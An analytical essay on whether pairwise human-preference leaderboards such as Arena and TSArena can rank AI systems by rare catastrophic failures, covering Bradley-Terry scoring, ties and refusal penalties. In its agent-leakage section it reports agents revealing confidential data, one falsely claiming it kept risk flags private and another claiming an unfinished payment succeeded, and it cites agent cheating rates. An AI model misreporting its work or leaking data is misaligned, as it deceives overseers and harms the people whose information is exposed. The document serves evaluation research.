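# Can pairwise human preference voting measure rare catastrophic failures?

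## Voting leaderboards and rare catastrophic failures

A voting leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems based on people's choices between pairs of answers. A visitor to a website types a prompt, two unnamed systems answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical procedure turns many thousands of these votes into a score for each system, which determines its rank. The best-known voting leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), ranks systems by how much people like their answers. At least two groups have since built versions of it for safety. For safety, typical answers matter less than rare terrible ones, such as a system handing over somebody's private data once in a hundred thousand conversations, or refusing a dangerous request 999 times and complying on the thousandth.

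TSArena (The Safety Arena) is a simple example. The site gives two systems the same adversarial prompt, one written to draw out bad behaviour, and shows the two answers side by side. Visitors vote on which system handled the situation better, and learn the names only afterwards. The prompts cover 12 categories, including jailbreak resistance, privacy, self-harm, financial fraud and medical misinformation, and the systems come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and others. The site held 500 of these blind comparisons, called battles, when its builders announced it. They had a fair reason to build it, since the companies that make the most capable systems also do much of the safety testing of those systems, and most public benchmarks measure knowledge or popularity.

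The builders acknowledge that the number of battles for each pair of systems is still growing and that voters may prefer a refusal that sounds confident to one that shows more thought. They also acknowledge that the site has no panel of expert reviewers and no weighted scoring.

The small numbers are a bigger problem than that list suggests. Spread evenly, 500 battles come to about 42 per category. If only six systems took part, one from each developer named above, they would form 15 pairs, and each pair would have about 33 battles, fewer than three of them on privacy. Five hundred battles contain 1,000 answers, so if the systems failed on one adversarial prompt in a thousand, the whole collection would contain one failure on average. TSArena can collect more votes, but it is much less clear that more votes of this kind would ever produce a ranking by rare failures.

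An earlier paper, *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), described a "Safety Arena" in which users rate two anonymous answers for helpfulness and safety. The arena offers 12 built-in ways to make a prompt more adversarial and an AI tool to help users judge the answers. It had just opened and had too little data to include in the first ranking, which scored 26 systems using automated tests on 57 datasets.

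### From prompt to score

A battle on Arena begins when a visitor types a prompt of their choice and two systems answer it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their paper *Chatbot Arena* that they set no questions of their own because they wanted varied prompts that resemble real use. A visitor who cannot choose between the answers can continue the conversation until one system does better, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The systems' names appear after the vote, and Arena's *How It Works* still describes the same sequence. The designers preferred comparisons to scores out of ten because a crowd of strangers will never share a scoring standard, while nearly anyone can pick one of two answers.

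Turning votes into scores takes a formula. Give each system a number $\theta$ for its strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that system A beats system B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. Adding 5 to every system's strength does not change the probabilities, because the 5 cancels. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the other scores in the same table.

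Nobody observes the strengths directly. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Write $y = 1$ for a vote for A and $y = 0$ for a vote for B, and write $P$ for the probability above. The computer then maximises the sum, over all battles, of

$$y \log P + (1 - y) \log (1 - P)$$

Chiang and colleagues' site pairs systems of similar strength more often because those pairs are the hardest to separate. To keep these frequent pairs from dominating the fit, they give each battle a weight inversely proportional to how often its pair comes up.

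Leaderboards seldom print $\theta$. They stretch it onto the scale that chess players know, which Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, write as

$$\text{Elo} = 1500 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta$$

The 1500 is an arbitrary anchor. The multiplier, about 173.7, makes a lead of 400 points equal to odds of 10 to 1. With $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the two systems' scores on the Elo scale, the first formula becomes

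$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 battles against B. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and 400 times 0.25 is 100, so A leads by 100 points. With only 100 battles, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from roughly 30 to roughly 170 points. If B leads a third system, C, by 100 points, then A leads C by 200, which corresponds to 76 wins in 100. The formula gives that prediction even if A and C have never been compared directly, so a leaderboard can rank hundreds of systems in one list when many pairs have few or no battles.

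The formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. The usual rule, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the research group that started the platform, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which means setting $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$ in the sum above. If A wins 50 battles, B wins 22, and 28 end in ties, each side gets 14 more wins. The count becomes 64 to 36, and A's lead is again 100 points. Discarding the ties leaves a count of 50 to 22 and a lead of about 143 points, so the choice of tie rule changes the lead by about 43 points.

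It also relies on a doubtful interpretation of ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed about 160,000 real Arena battles from three datasets, in which 30 to 40% of battles were ties, and predicted each outcome from the ratings so far. The predictions were more accurate when ties did not change the ratings, with an average relative gain of 0.5% to 3% depending on the rating system. In a sample of 3,000 battles, prompts that an AI grader had marked as very easy were 37% more likely to end in a tie. Across the full text dataset, how close the two systems' ratings were made hardly any difference to the chance of a tie. The gain in accuracy is small, but the explanation matters for safety votes because two systems that both refuse an obviously dangerous request will often tie, and the tie reflects the request more than the systems.

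Voters can also mark both answers as bad, but $y$ can only be 0, ½ or 1, so no value distinguishes two good answers from two bad ones. If "both are bad" is counted as a tie in the fit, a battle in which both systems gave dangerous help draws their scores together exactly as a battle in which both refused would.

Chatbot Arena did not always fit all its votes at once. At first it used the Elo system as chess players do, updating the ratings after every battle:

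$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is A's result (1, ½ or 0), $E_A$ is the probability of a win that the old ratings implied, and $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating. The order of the battles matters under this rule. If A and B both start at 1000, with $K = 32$, and A wins the first battle, A gains 16 points and leads 1016 to 984. If B then wins the second, which is a mild upset, A loses about 17.5 points and ends nearly 3 points behind B, although each has won once. If B wins first and A second, A finishes ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the two systems equal scores in either order.

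This sensitivity is useful for rating chess players, because their skill changes and recent games should count for more. An AI system with fixed weights doesn't improve or decline. LMSYS gave that as one reason for switching to a Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023. The other was that the platform has the full record of battles, so it needs no running update. The group had found the sequential ratings unstable and had been shuffling the battles into 1,000 different orders to steady them. The new method requires the system behind a name to stay the same. Companies can change a hosted system without notice, so the group began to list dated versions separately. Two versions of GPT-4 that had shared one entry were 49 points apart, and the group could not determine why.

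### What the method was for

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the formula in 1929 to rank players in chess tournaments. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in a 1952 paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations adopted, and described it in a 1978 book.

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) applied pairwise voting and Elo ratings to chatbots in *Chatbot Arena*, a blog post of 3 May 2023. They had opened the voting site a week earlier with a handful of open-source systems and had 4,700 votes on nine of them. Vicuna-13B, the group's own system, led with 1169 points, and StableLM came last with 858, a gap that corresponds to about six wins for every loss. They used human votes because it is very hard to write a program that marks answers to open-ended questions. They chose Elo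 ratings because the method promised to handle many systems, place a new one after relatively few trials, and produce a single ranking.

By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of about 8,000 votes per system. The project later became a company, LMArena (now Arena), which counted more than 400 systems and tens of millions of battles. LMArena also published the code behind its leaderboards, which it then still computed by fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

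The top scores are now very close. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall table with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula above, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of battles. The whole top ten fell within about 15 points, so the first-placed system should beat the tenth about 52 times in 100. To account for this, Arena shows the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow beside each system's rank, and it treats two systems as tied when those ranges overlap. Close scores also give developers a reason to enter several near-copies of one system in the hope that luck lifts one of them. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which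 this tactic succeeds.

The designers set out to measure preference, and none of this is a fault in a tool for that purpose. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether answers are judged against a known right answer or by human preference. They put their own platform under fresh questions and human preference. Its prompts are also mostly harmless, with an automatic filter flagging about 3% of requests as unsafe. Arena's first safety ranking of AI agents, published in December 2026, used models instead of votes to grade the results, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. TSArena and the Libra arena still use voting but changed what people vote on.

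### Rare failures and how many of them to expect

A system's failure rate is the probability that one use of it, drawn from a specified kind of use, ends in a particular failure. The kind of use must be specified because the same system has one rate for homework questions, another for medical questions, and a third, probably much higher, for requests from people trying to break it.

A tail-risk property of a system is one that depends on failures that are rare per use and severe when they happen. TSArena's categories of jailbreak resistance and privacy are tail-risk properties, at least for systems that rarely fail at them. Politeness is not, because a rude reply does little damage and people notice a rude system within an hour.

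A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public contests in attacking them, similarly describes jailbreaking as tricking a model into bypassing its restrictions. Leakage occurs when a system discloses information it holds to a person or program that should not receive it. For example, an office assistant with access to personnel files leaks information if it tells one employee another's salary.

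The salary could come out by accident if someone asks an ordinary question about the budget and the assistant draws on the wrong file. The failure rate over ordinary use is the right measure of such accidents, because ordinary use produces them. It doesn't measure the risk from a colleague who sets out to learn the salary, because that colleague chooses the questions, notices which ones nearly work, and tries again. Even if a prompt turns up by chance only once in a million conversations, its rarity offers no protection against someone who already has it and can send it at will.

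For failures that somebody tries to cause, testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure for a stated set of attackers, targets and rules. The rate needs a threat model, which states who might cause the failure and with what skill, resources and number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists both attack success rates and rates of failures that nobody sought. It gives a 5.7% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A separate test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks that nobody has tampered with, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The 5.7% applies to the attacks in the chemical weapons test, not to conversations in general. Using it to estimate the number of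 incidents would also require estimates of how many people make such attempts, how skilled they are and how long they persist.

For accidental failures, the expected number of failures is $n \times p$, where $p$ is the failure rate and $n$ is the number of uses. A system that fails once in a million uses is nearly safe for any one user, but at a billion uses a day it fails 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. The table compares three failure rates from the perspectives of a company that runs a system and a person who uses it ten times a day for a year.

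| Failure rate | Expected failures a day at 1 million uses | Expected failures a day at 1 billion uses | Chance that the person meets at least one in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.36% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 (one every 1,000 days) | 1 | 0.0004% |

The last column comes from $1 - (1 - p)^{n}$ with $n = 3{,}650$, which treats the uses as independent, but real failures may well cluster. If a new kind of document confuses a system, everyone who uploads one that week may get the same leak, and a daily average will hide the cluster. The count also leaves out severity. Some operators might tolerate a thousand leaked email addresses a day but not a thousand leaked medical records.

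The system in the middle row of the table, which fails once in a million uses, is hard for a voting leaderboard to assess. Of every thousand people who use it ten times a day for a year, about 996 will never see it fail, so their opinions of it won't reflect the failure. Suppose a rival system fails once in ten million uses. At a billion uses a day, the rival would fail 100 times and the first system 1,000 times, so a company that chose the rival would avoid 900 failures a day. If the two systems were compared in battles on ordinary prompts, a failure by either one would appear about once in 900,000 battles, and voters would decide all the others on something else.

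## What a Bradley-Terry score measures

A Bradley-Terry score summarises how often a system wins, averaged over its battles. A leak that appears in one battle in 900,000 therefore hardly changes the score, and the fitting method determines how much it can.

### Average wins and the Borda count

At the maximum-likelihood strengths, nudging any one system up or down no longer makes the recorded votes more probable. For system A, that condition works out as

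$$\sum_{\text{A's battles}} y \;=\; \sum_{\text{A's battles}} P$$

where $y$ is again A's result in each battle and $P$ its predicted chance of winning. A's actual wins must equal the wins its score predicts, as Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain for sports teams. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the argument also runs the other way. If you require that each competitor's total wins contain everything the results can tell you about its strength, you arrive at the Bradley-Terry model.

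Suppose there are three systems and each pair meets 100 times. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times and C beats A 70 times. Every pair has a clear favourite, but each system wins 100 of its 200 battles, so the fit gives all three the same score. If all the results were reversed, so that B beat A 70 times and so on, the scores would stay the same. Once the totals are fixed, it makes no difference which battles a system won or why.

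When every pair is compared equally often, ranking systems by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. If A's score is higher than B's, A has a higher predicted chance than B of beating each of the other systems, and a better than even chance of beating B. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and since predicted wins equal actual wins, A must have won more.

Real leaderboards are not balanced like this. The weights that LMSYS introduced are meant to recover the scores that evenly spread pairings would produce, and Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says the scores stay unbiased however the site picks its pairs. But the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports tests in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when each system had a similar number of comparisons. "Unbiased"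 also means only that the fit targets the right average, and that average may be the wrong quantity to measure for safety.

Voting theorists have a name for a ranking by average wins. In a Borda count with $n$ candidates, each voter ranks them all, and the top candidate gets $n$ points, the next $n-1$, and so on down. A candidate's points on a ballot are one more than the number of rivals ranked below it, so adding up the ballots is the same as counting head-to-head wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define the Borda count of an option $a$ among a set of options $\mathcal{A}$ as

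$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison favours $a$ over $b$. They prove that with unlimited, evenly spread comparisons, Bradley-Terry scores put the options in exactly this order, even if the model's assumptions about voters are false. Their subject was the training of chatbots on human preferences. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, apply the result to AI leaderboards, mainly because the Borda count has well-known weaknesses against strategic voters.

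### A leak in one battle in a thousand

Suppose system A wins 55% of its ordinary battles against system B but leaks a secret in one battle in 1,000. Suppose also, in the method's favor, that the voter always notices the leak and votes for B. A's overall win rate is $0.999 \times 0.55 = 0.54945$, or 54.945%. On the Elo scale, the leaks reduce A's lead by about 0.4 points, from about 34.9 to about 34.5. In September 2026, Arena reported an uncertainty ten times as large for its two leading systems.

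| How often A leaks | A's win rate against B | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 34.9 |
| 1 battle in 1,000 | 54.945% | 34.5 |
| 1 battle in 100 | 54.45% | 31.0 |
| 1 battle in 11 | 50% | 0 |

A keeps its lead until it leaks a secret in one battle in eleven. At that rate, it ties on this scoring with an assistant that never leaks, even though no company would knowingly deploy an assistant that leaked so often.

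Collecting more votes doesn't make a preference ranking a better measure of safety. Arena's *FAQ* says the leaderboard becomes more reliable and representative as visitors vote more, which is true of a preference ranking. With 100 battles between A and B, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead would run from about −34 to +103 points, too wide to tell which system was ahead. With 10,000 battles it would run from about 28 to 41, and with a million from about 33.8 to 35.2. By then A would have leaked 1,000 times and would still clearly rank above B, so the extra votes would make anyone reading the table as a safety ranking more certain of the wrong order.

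### Severity, absolute level and perfect records

A vote records which answer won but not how much worse the other one was. Suppose that in 1,000 battles, A gives the slightly better answer 550 times and B gives it 449 times. In the remaining battle, A reveals somebody's medical records and loses the vote. The count is 550 to 450, and A leads by about 35 points. If a slightly worse answer does one unit of harm, A does 101 fewer units of harm than B in the ordinary battles. B is therefore the better system if the leak is more than 101 times as bad as a slightly worse answer, but the score is the same however bad the leak is.

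Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of the same effect that doesn't involve a disaster. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most of the customers are well off and would slightly prefer to see something else. The few who need the grant need it badly, but they get only one vote each, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show why this happens in general. In each situation, the Borda count credits an option with the share of alternatives that it beats. An option that beats none of them gets zero, the lowest possible credit, whether it is slightly worse than the others or catastrophic.

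They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The Bradley-Terry order does match the order of average benefit if every option's benefit varies around its own average in the same random pattern. Many everyday differences between chatbots may come close enough to meeting this condition, but the difference between a system with a rare disastrous answer and one with none does not.

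The LMSYS paper notes that its approach extends to votes that record how strongly people prefer an answer, as numbers between 0 and 1. But even a catastrophic failure can't score below 0. In the example above, if each slight preference is entered as 0.51 to 0.49 and the leak as a total loss, 0 to 1, A collects about 500.5 of the 1,000 available points and stays ahead. For the leak to outweigh the slight preferences, the preferred answer in each would have to score less than 0.505, and a worse leak would require a score even closer to 0.5.

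Only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, so a score of 1,500 can't indicate an absolute level of safety as a boiler's pressure rating can.

To see what this does to a safety ranking, suppose voters judge nothing but safety. They prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one and otherwise press "tie", which counts as half a win. If A fails on a fraction $q_A$ of the prompts and B on a fraction $q_B$, A's win rate is

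$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q_B - q_A}{2}$$

The score reflects only the difference between the systems' failure rates. If A never fails and B fails on 10% of dangerous requests, A scores 55% and leads by 34.9 points. If A fails on 80% and B on 90%, the score and the lead are the same. In the second case, A would top its table despite helping with 80% of dangerous requests. Positions can also depend on which other systems are in the table. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of systems from a set of Arena votes and refitted the model, some of the remaining systems moved by up to four places relative to one another.

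A safe system can cause a different problem, because a system that never loses has no finite maximum-likelihood score. Suppose A has won all 20 of its battles against B. A lead of 400 points gives that record a probability of about 15%, 800 points gives it 82%, and 1,200 points gives it 98%. Each increase improves the fit, so no finite lead fits best. Twenty thousand straight wins would also give an infinite lead, although they are far better evidence.

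The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are all finite except when you can split the competitors into two groups such that one group won every game between them. Butler and Whelan give an example with four teams. Teams a and b beat each other once, as do c and d, and a beats c in the only game between the pairs. Every team has won and lost at least once, but the fit still makes a and b infinitely stronger than c and d because of one game that neither b nor d played in.

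To get around this, Butler and Whelan suggest reporting the share of games each team would win if it played all the others equally often, which is 83% for a and b and 17% for c and d. These shares are finite, but they still depend on one game. Arena has described a version of its fit with a penalty on large strengths, which guarantees a single finite solution, but the score then depends partly on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the squared strengths, 20 wins out of 20 give A a lead of about 370 points, and if the penalty is one tenth as large, the lead is about 680. The scores of systems that have not yet failed, which are the most important ones to measure for a safety ranking, would therefore partly reflect a setting in the software.

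### One number for two properties

Even if all these repairs worked, a single score would still mix everyday quality with rare failures. For example, system A never leaks and wins 55% of its battles against system B. System C writes better and would win 60% against B if it never leaked, but it leaks in one battle in twelve and loses those, so its win rate is $\tfrac{11}{12} \times 0.60$, which is also 55%. A and C get the same score, so a reader can't tell from the table which one leaks.

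The same kind of averaging already hides large differences on ordinary leaderboards. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 systems, with prompts in 116 languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in a ranking fitted only to votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages. The overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only about a tenth of the votes, even though it had been fitted to those same votes. This is partly because Arena deliberately pairs similar systems, as the researchers acknowledge. Rankings fitted to single languages or language families separated the systems much more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes, so small samples can't fully explain the sharper separation. Differences between languages are also relatively easy to study, because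 there were plenty of votes to split and each was labelled by language. An analyst studying a leak that appears in one battle in 1,000 would have far less data to split.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to score chatbot answers using human comparisons, some made for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. One version produced a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. Ranking by the middle of the range put the harmful answer first for 32.1% of the prompts. Ranking by the bottom of the range, the score that only 1% of the predicted values fell below, did so for 13.4%, and was just as accurate at picking the more helpful of two harmless answers. The bottom of the range therefore contained information about danger that was missing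 from the middle. An ordinary leaderboard doesn't include such a range, since its intervals show how uncertain the average is, not how bad the worst answers are.

### A separate ranking for safety

Defenders of voting have a good reply to much of this, which is that a site doesn't have to measure safety with everyday votes. It could show only adversarial prompts, ask voters only which answer was safer, and publish the result as a separate ranking. TSArena already does something close to this. The three parts of the reply succeed to different degrees.

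Adversarial prompts make failures more common, so voters are more likely to see them. A system that leaks once in 100,000 ordinary conversations might leak on one adversarial prompt in 20. But the ranking then depends on which adversarial prompts the site uses. Suppose A fails on 2% of privacy prompts and 12% of jailbreak prompts, and B fails on 8% and 4%. With four privacy prompts for every jailbreak prompt, A fails 4% of the time and B 7.2%, and A leads by 11 rating points. With the proportions reversed, A fails 10% of the time and B 4.8%, and B leads by 18, though neither system has changed. On ordinary leaderboards, Fleisig and colleagues found that win rates differ so much between kinds of prompt that somebody could raise a system's rank just by asking questions that suit it.

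Publishing a ranking for each category helps if the categories are the right ones. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) compared hand-labelled subject categories with groups that an algorithm formed partly from which systems did well on which questions. Rankings based on the algorithm's groups fitted comparisons on new questions better, by an average of 17.64 percentage points on the paper's measure of ranking quality. The paper used standard capability benchmarks, so the figure may not carry over to safety. I expect hand-labelled safety categories to have the same problem, though, because "privacy" covers many unlike situations, just as "mathematics" does. To rank systems for ordinary use or against a determined attacker, the site would also need to know how often each kind of prompt comes up, which it cannot learn from the votes.

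Asking voters only about safety can stop everyday quality from masking failures. In the same experiments, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained ordinary single-score models on each set of comparisons. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both sets and 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness. The harmlessness model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a site would need both rankings. The test prompts were known jailbreaks and every pair contained a harmful answer, so the result doesn't show that a separate safety question would find harm that rarely appears.

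For a leaderboard, the benefit also depends on how the site counts ties. Suppose system A fails on one prompt in 10,000 and system B on one in 1,000, and voters choose "tie" whenever both answers are safe. If a tie counts as half a win, A wins 50.045% of the time and leads by 0.3 points. If the site discards ties and the two systems fail independently, A wins about ten of every eleven remaining battles and leads by 400 points. A system's strength is then the logarithm of its odds of not failing, plus an unknown constant. This is the strongest case for pairwise voting, because a tenfold difference in failure rate produces a large gap in scores. But only about one battle in 900 would count, and a system with no failures would again have an infinite score. Under this rule, a pair that failed on one prompt in 100 and one in 10 would show a gap of about 417 points, nearly the same as the gap for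 the much safer pair.

All of this assumes that voters can recognise a failure and will ignore style when asked to. Even then, a vote would not record how severe a failure was. If both systems fail, voters can pick the milder failure, which gives some information about relative severity. If only one fails, it loses one battle whether it disclosed an office phone number or a patient's file.

Publishing the safety ranking separately means one score no longer has to represent two properties, but the ranking still doesn't show any system's absolute level of safety. A site could add a reference system with a known failure rate and estimate the other systems' rates from how far their scores are from its score. However, someone would first have to count the reference system's failures, and could count the other systems' failures the same way.

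A simpler repair is to ask voters which answers failed, using four buttons: only the first, only the second, both, or neither. A system's failure rate on those prompts is then the share of its battles in which voters marked its answer as a failure. This rate is the absolute level that the Bradley-Terry fit removes. The existing "both are bad" button collects a rough version of this information, but Moondra and colleagues, who were studying preferences, left those votes out.

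Arena has begun to measure failures separately from preferences. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced an Alignment Index for AI agents on 8 October 2026, built from signals such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished work. Four days later, it changed its measure of how well agents handle the command line to count failures per call. The measure had previously scored how quickly an agent recovered from its errors, so an agent that made none got no credit.

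## What voters can see and how well they judge it

Asking voters which answers failed works only if they can recognise a failure, and the text of an answer often doesn't contain enough information for that. For example, a voter who sees a phone number in an answer can't tell from the digits whether the system made it up, which would be a harmless mistake, or memorised a real person's number from its training text, which would be a leak.

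Dangerous instructions are hard to judge for a different reason. Suppose two systems are asked for help making a poison. One gives a method that would work, and the other gives confident nonsense. The first answer is far more dangerous because it is correct, but only a chemist would know that. Most voters would see only that both systems agreed to help, and might well call it a tie.

AI agents, which use tools such as email and databases to carry out tasks, can also fail in places the voter never looks at.

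### Leaks outside the chat

The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes studied such leaks in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker involved, such as welcoming new employees, processing a refund, booking a flight and turning internal support records into a public help page. Each task exposed the agent to sensitive information. Each institute built its own test environment, and three unnamed agents attempted every task ten times in both, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth AI model played the user and graded the runs, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. The criteria covered both correctness, such as whether the agent booked a meeting for the right time, and safety, such as whether an email gave away a password.

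In one task, the agent schedules a meeting with an outside company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The meeting notes mention that the agent's side may sue the outside company. If the agent reports that it booked the meeting and sent the summary, the user can't tell whether the summary mentioned the possible lawsuit. The grader could check this because it read the text that the agent passed to the email program.

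Seventeen runs hit a time or length limit. Of the other 703, 387 met every correctness criterion, but only 189 of those also met every safety criterion. Even allowing for the few runs in which the agent never reached a step where it could leak anything, the agents did the whole job correctly but mishandled data in at least 173 runs. A voter who judged those runs only by whether the work got done would have found nothing wrong with them.

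Sometimes the voter can see the leak but has no reason to object to it. In a task about a late delivery, a pushy customer demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep confidential. In Singapore's environment, two of the three agents met every correctness criterion in every run but never met all the safety criteria. The third met all the safety criteria every time. A voter in the customer's position would probably have preferred one of the first two, since the third withheld what the customer was asking for.

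An agent's own account of its work can also be wrong. During the refund task, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and later reported that it had kept them private. Another agent said a flight payment had gone through while the browser still showed the payment page, then added the flights to the user's calendar.

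An incompetent agent can also look safe, because it can't leak a confidential file it never opens. Baek and colleagues recorded a safety criterion as "not applicable" when the agent never reached the relevant step. This happened for 0% to 19.1% of safety criteria, depending on the agent and setting. A vote has no equivalent category, so the less capable agent could win a safety comparison by failing early.

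The institutes designed these tasks to tempt the agents, so the results don't show how often agents leak in everyday use. The scores also varied with the environment. On Singapore's tasks, the safest agent was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment, but in only 35% in Korea's. The finding that matters for voting is that much of the evidence was in the record of the agent's actions. A leaderboard could show voters that record, but some tasks took an average of about 60 steps, and few visitors to a website would read two such records before voting.

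### How people vote on refusals

Voters can easily see a refusal, which is the most common safe response to a dangerous request, and they tend to dislike it. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena battles in which the visitor sent a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. The categories include ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality; technical refusals, which cite a lack of information or ability; and disclaimers, which give a warning and then attempt an answer.

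| Type of answer | Number of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won 13% of the time against a normal answer, and ethical refusals won 4%. After Pasch adjusted for the systems involved, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt, ethical refusals lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and technical refusals by 21.

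These figures allow a rough estimate of how much refusing lowers a system's leaderboard rating. If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal scores 8% plus half of 41%, or 28.5%. Suppose a system refuses on ethical grounds in 2.7% of its battles, the average in this dataset, and scores 50% in the rest. Its overall score is then about 49.4%, which lowers its Elo rating by about 4 points. In the earlier example, leaking a secret in one battle in 1,000 lowered system A's rating by only 0.4 points.

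Some of this penalty is fair. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusing those makes a system less useful without making anybody safer. But the penalty remained on prompts that the filter did flag, where ethical refusals won 11% of battles and lost 43%. On prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% and lost 34%. Longer ethical refusals did better than short ones.

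Pasch's comparison can't fully separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the kind of prompt that provokes one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out this weakness and tries to get around it by comparing what users did after a system refused a request with what they did after the same system answered a nearly identical one. Such pairs exist because chatbots generate text partly at random. In 7 of the 13 combinations of system and dataset with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Sending another message is not a vote, but the result suggests that refusals themselves put some people off, though less consistently than the Arena figures might imply.

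People may even prefer a failure to a refusal. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with answers the chatbot had made up than with refusals. Adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to model how people choose between chatbots and concluded that strict refusal policies at the companies with the best systems let weaker open-source systems compete for users with risky prompts.

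The penalty also depends on who is judging. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), the AI models GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same battles. AI judges call far fewer ties than people do, so the ratio of wins to losses gives the fairest comparison. For ethical refusals, the ratio was 0.16 with human voters, 0.46 with Llama and 0.62 with GPT-4o. For technical refusals, the ratios were much closer, at 0.35, 0.37 and 0.45 respectively. Replacing human voters with AI judges could therefore raise a cautious system's ranking even if the system itself didn't change.

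### Asking voters about safety instead

Arena asked these voters only which answer they preferred, and someone who asked for a joke can reasonably prefer an answer that tells one to an answer that lectures them. Visitors to a site such as TSArena know they are there to judge safety, so they may well vote for the kind of refusals that Arena's voters vote against.

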